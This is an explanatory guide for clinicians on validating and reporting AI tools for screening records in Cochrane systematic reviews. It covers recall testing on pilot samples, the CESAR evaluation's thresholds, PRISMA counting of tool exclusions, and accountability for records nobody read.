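MECIR is Cochrane's list of standards for reviews of treatments. Standard C39, as Cochrane has long worded it, requires at least two people to judge independently whether each study meets the criteria, and requires the team to decide beforehand how to settle disagreements. Having two people screen titles and abstracts is desirable but not mandatory. A program therefore can't be one of the two reviewers who make the final decision from the full text, but it could be the second reviewer of abstracts. Flemyng and colleagues mention that role only for rapid reviews, in which one person often screens the abstracts alone.

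It is less clear whether a program may reject abstracts that nobody reads. The two people C39 requires would never see those studies, yet RAISE would allow this once the program has been validated, and some review teams already use Cochrane's classifier for randomised trials this way. A clinician planning this for a Cochrane review should get the editor's agreement while writing the protocol.

The New Republic quotes Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist in systematic reviews, who complained that the guidance "tells people what to do, without telling them how to do it". The 2026 version of RAISE partly addresses this complaint with its grades and a set of questions for choosing a tool, but it sets no pass mark. Flemyng acknowledges that reviewers haven't agreed on how good a tool must be, or how certain a team must be of its performance.

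### Testing the tool on the review's own records

To validate a tool, the team labels a sample of the review's own records, runs the tool on the same records, and counts how many of the relevant ones it found. The sample has to be random, because records from the top of a ranking are the easiest for a tool to classify. Two people should label the records without seeing the tool's decisions. When calculating recall, the team should count only studies that also pass full-text screening, because rejecting a doubtful abstract does no harm if people would have excluded the study at that stage.

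The clinician also needs one set of records for writing the prompt and another for testing it. Flemyng and Lenkewitz illustrate why with the example of two medical students. Kai saw a leaked copy of the final exam and scored 95%, while Ren scored 68% without seeing it. If the clinician rewrites her prompt until it gets the pilot records right, the prompt's score on those records is as unreliable as Kai's exam score. She should also write her recall target into the protocol before the test. Otherwise, after a result of 88%, she may persuade herself that 85% was enough all along.

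How much a perfect score proves depends on the number of relevant records in the sample. Suppose there are 20 and the tool finds them all. If its true recall is *r*, the chance of this happening is *r*²⁰. With a true recall of 90%, that chance is 12%, so a tool that misses one study in ten would get a perfect score about one time in eight. The lower limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of *r* at which the chance falls to 5%:

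*r*²⁰ = 0.05, so *r* = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861.

True recall could therefore be as low as about 86%. If the tool had missed one of the 20, the lower limit would be 78%.

| Relevant records in the sample, all found | Recall could be as low as | Records to label if 1% are relevant | Records to label if 3% are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 1,000 | about 330 |
| 20 | 86% | 2,000 | about 670 |
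| 29 | 90% | 2,900 | about 970 |
| 59 | 95% | 5,900 | about 1,970 |

Most medical reviews don't contain the 59 relevant records needed to show 95% recall. A clinician who sets 95% as the target for the lower limit usually can't meet it, however good the tool is. She can set and report a lower target, or add relevant studies from an older review on a similar question, although studies that people have already found may also be easier for the tool to find.

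Recall for the whole review would be higher than the tool's 86%, because people have already screened the pilot sample. In the example of 5,000 records, a pilot of 2,000 would contain about 20 of the 50 relevant studies. If the tool then screened the other 3,000 with a recall of 86%, it would miss about 4 of the remaining 30, and the review would include 46 of the 50, or 92%. The pilot would take two people about 30 hours each, but they would have to read those abstracts anyway if they screened by hand.

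Flemyng and colleagues are more lenient than RAISE about such tests. They write that a team "may need to" pilot a tool, depending on how certain the team is of the tool's performance, and that justified use in a similar review could be the basis for using it again. The large differences in recall between topics are still a good reason to run the pilot. A team using a language model should also run it several times on the sample, since its answers can change between runs.

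### CESAR

Cochrane is testing tools in its own reviews through CESAR, the project that Tahmasebi and colleagues are helping to set up. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) is the project's published protocol. CESAR's design, with a shared control group and replaceable tools, comes from the platform trials of treatments during the Covid-19 pandemic.

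The investigators plan to include 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, chosen for convenience, and to allocate the tools by block randomisation. For each update, they will compare people alone, people helped by a tool, and a tool alone, separately for abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. They will measure accuracy, time and ease of use, and run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether recall stays the same.

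The CESAR researchers will also trace how errors affect the combined results and the certainty of the evidence. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, principal investigator Gartlehner calls CESAR the first study that aims to quantify these effects. Kusa and Knoth had already estimated them by removing studies at random, but CESAR will examine errors that tools actually make in live reviews.

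Cochrane received 48 submissions and chose two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with five more in reserve. It stresses that selection is not an endorsement. Gartlehner discloses in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a set of slides for the US National Academies, that RTI International, one of his two institutions, took an equity stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He has no personal financial relationship with either company.

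The same slides list CESAR's screening thresholds of 80% and 95% sensitivity, and Flemyng gives the same figures. At interim analyses, the investigators drop a tool if its estimated sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For full-text screening, they apply the same two tests to specificity, with limits of 50% and 60%.

A tool can stay in CESAR without having shown 95% sensitivity, because the second test uses the upper limit of the confidence interval. Suppose a tool finds 18 of 20 relevant studies. Its sensitivity is 90%, with an interval of about 68% to 99%, so it stays. If it finds 180 of 200, its sensitivity is still 90%, but the upper limit falls to about 94% and the investigators drop it. A clinician who reads that a tool "met CESAR's thresholds" should therefore ask how many relevant studies the investigators tested it on. The number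 may be small, since an update often adds only a few new studies to a review.

In September 2026, Cochrane still expected the first findings later that year. The evidence will be limited. Gartlehner describes the analysis as exploratory and descriptive, and it will include at most 15 updates, which can cover only a small part of medicine.

### How much error users would accept

CESAR's sensitivity thresholds come from a survey that Flemyng (2025) presented in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*. The survey was open from 3 June to 2 July 2025 to anyone with an interest or experience in evidence synthesis and AI. Cochrane explained at the time that reviewers had not agreed on how correct a review should be, even when people do all the work.

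According to Gartlehner's slides, about a quarter of respondents would have accepted a tool that finds 80% of relevant studies, and only about a quarter expected 95% or more. Most respondents were therefore less demanding than the researchers who treat 95% as the usual threshold.

The survey measured the opinions of people who chose to take part. It took about 35 minutes to complete, which probably favoured people already keen on the subject. A developer can use the answers to judge what the market will tolerate, but they don't show how many missed studies would be safe for a clinician's patients.

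### What to record

Readers can judge machine screening only if the team has documented it properly. Scotti and colleagues found that teams often fail to report even their criterion for leaving records unread.

| What to record | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| The tool, its version, the model behind it and the dates of use | Whether published tests apply to the version the team used |
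| The prompt or settings, including the cut-off and every change | Whether they match the protocol, and whether another run gives the same result |
| The labels that people gave, including those in the pilot | Whether the reported recall is correct |
| Who or what decided each exclusion | Which records nobody read |
| Every override, with the original decision and the reason | How often people disagreed with the tool, and in which direction |
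| The stopping rule and the number of records left unread | How many studies could still be missing |

Flemyng and colleagues require authors to report the tool's name, version and dates, its purpose, the evidence that justifies it, its limitations and any interest they have in it. They also ask authors to publish prompts, outputs, data and code where practical. A later version of Cochrane's template, which Flemyng reproduces, adds how the team reviewed, verified or overrode the tool's output. Neither list includes the stopping rule or a log of who excluded each record, so a team could follow both and readers still couldn't tell which studies nobody had looked at.

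Such a log is easy to keep if the software builds it during screening. In ReviewPilot, described by Xue and colleagues, a user who overrules a decision has to select the criterion that applies and give a reason. The program keeps the original decision in the history, along with a copy of each set of criteria the user confirmed. It doesn't ask for a reason when the user agrees with the tool.

### How PRISMA counts exclusions

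PRISMA 2020 is the reporting standard that many medical journals use for systematic reviews. Under its checklist, authors should report how many people screened each record, whether they worked independently and what automation tools they used. Its flow diagram shows how many records the team had at each stage, with a separate line for records that a tool marked as ineligible before screening. For records excluded during screening, a footnote says that authors should report how many a human excluded and how many a tool did.

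The PRISMA flow diagram has no separate line for records left unread because a team stopped partway through a ranked list. The tool ranked those records last, but a person decided to stop. Counting them as human exclusions would be misleading because nobody read them, so the team should report them separately, along with the stopping rule. PRISMA also has no rule for counting a record that the tool rejected and a person then checked. Counting it under the person seems most informative, because the tool's total then includes only exclusions that nobody read.

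An entry for an invented review might look like this:

> We used Tool X 3.2 (Example Ltd), with language model M of 2 March 2026, to screen titles and abstracts on 9 March 2026. Supplement 1 contains the prompt, which we fixed before the test. Two reviewers first screened a random 2,000 of the 5,000 records without seeing the tool's decisions. The tool passed all 20 studies in this sample that proved eligible at full text. The one-sided 95% lower limit for recall was 86%, above the 85% minimum in our protocol. The tool then screened the other 3,000 records and rejected 2,380. One reviewer checked a random 238 of these and overruled the tool on two, neither of which proved eligible. Two reviewers read all 620 records that the tool passed, so we needed no stopping rule. They also read every full text. People excluded 2,706 records, the tool alone excluded 2,142, and 152 went to full text. If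 recall were at its lower limit, the tool would have missed about four eligible studies. Supplement 2 gives the tool's decision, each reviewer's decision and any override for every record. We have no financial interest in Tool X.

The reviewers in this example read abstracts 5,478 times, which took about 82 hours at 0.9 minutes per reading. Two people screening all 5,000 records would have needed 150 hours. The test therefore uses a good part of the time the tool could save. In a much smaller review, the test might not be worth running, and screening by hand would then be the better choice.

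### Answering for exclusions that nobody read

Under the joint statement, the clinician who signs the review is responsible for the 2,142 unread exclusions and can't blame the program for them. What counts as human oversight of those exclusions is less clear. Flemyng argues that a team has met the oversight requirement once it has assessed the tool, shown that it won't compromise the review and reported how it was used. On that reading, people have to oversee the decision to use the tool but don't have to look at each exclusion.

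Flemyng and Lenkewitz give an example that fits this reading, in which a team is preparing a continually updated review for national policy under considerable time pressure. If the tool performs acceptably, it could make the decisions on titles and abstracts, as long as it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. Yet in the same slides they say AI should be "a companion, not a replacement", which is hard to reconcile with a tool that makes the decisions.

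The argument for accepting responsibility on these terms is that clinicians already answer for work they haven't checked. When two colleagues divide the abstracts between them, each is responsible for exclusions that only the other has seen. A team that has tested its tool may know more about the tool's error rate than about a colleague's. But a colleague can explain a decision afterwards and shares responsibility for it, whereas the people who choose to use a program bear all the responsibility for its decisions.

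A clinician can reasonably answer for an error rate she has measured. She can tell readers that the tool probably missed no more than about four studies, explain how she got that estimate, and let them decide whether it is good enough for their purpose. She can't vouch for an exclusion she hasn't read, and shouldn't imply otherwise. If she hasn't tested the tool on her own question, she doesn't know the error rate either, and readers can infer very little from her signature about how complete the review is.

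She also needs to be able to correct mistakes. If a reader writes to say that a trial is missing, she should be able to find out within minutes whether the search missed it, the tool rejected it or a person did. If it was the tool, she can look for similar records among its other exclusions. Without a log, she could add the trial but wouldn't know how many others had been missed for the same reason.

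### What closed tools prevent outsiders from checking

The clinician has to justify many facts that only the company selling the tool knows. Flemyng and colleagues complain that commercial interests often drive AI development and that developers are often opaque about limitations. They call on developers to publish how a tool works, the data used to train and test it, and its strengths and weaknesses. Authors who publish with the four organisations have to comply with what is asked of them, but developers don't, so a clinician may have to justify a tool whose maker won't give her the evidence.

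If the company doesn't disclose the training data, outsiders can't tell whether the model had already seen the reviews used to test it, which would make its score as doubtful as Kai's. If the company hides the instructions it adds to the user's criteria, they can't tell why the tool includes or excludes a borderline study. If it replaces the model without notice, neither they nor the clinician can repeat the screening.

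Flemyng lists several reasons to reject a tool, including performance claims that come only from the developer, outputs that nobody can monitor or audit, and terms that let the developer train its models on uploaded content with no way to opt out. She also advises writing to developers with questions, because some published the missing information after Cochrane asked for it. If a developer doesn't respond, the clinician has another reason to choose a different tool.

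A team can test even a closed tool locally, since the test needs only the tool's decisions and the team's own labels. The result applies only to the version tested, so if the company updates the model during a review, the team has to repeat the pilot before relying on the tool for the remaining records. The decision log is also useful to outsiders who can't run the tool. With the identifier of every rejected record, they can look up the abstracts and screen a sample themselves.
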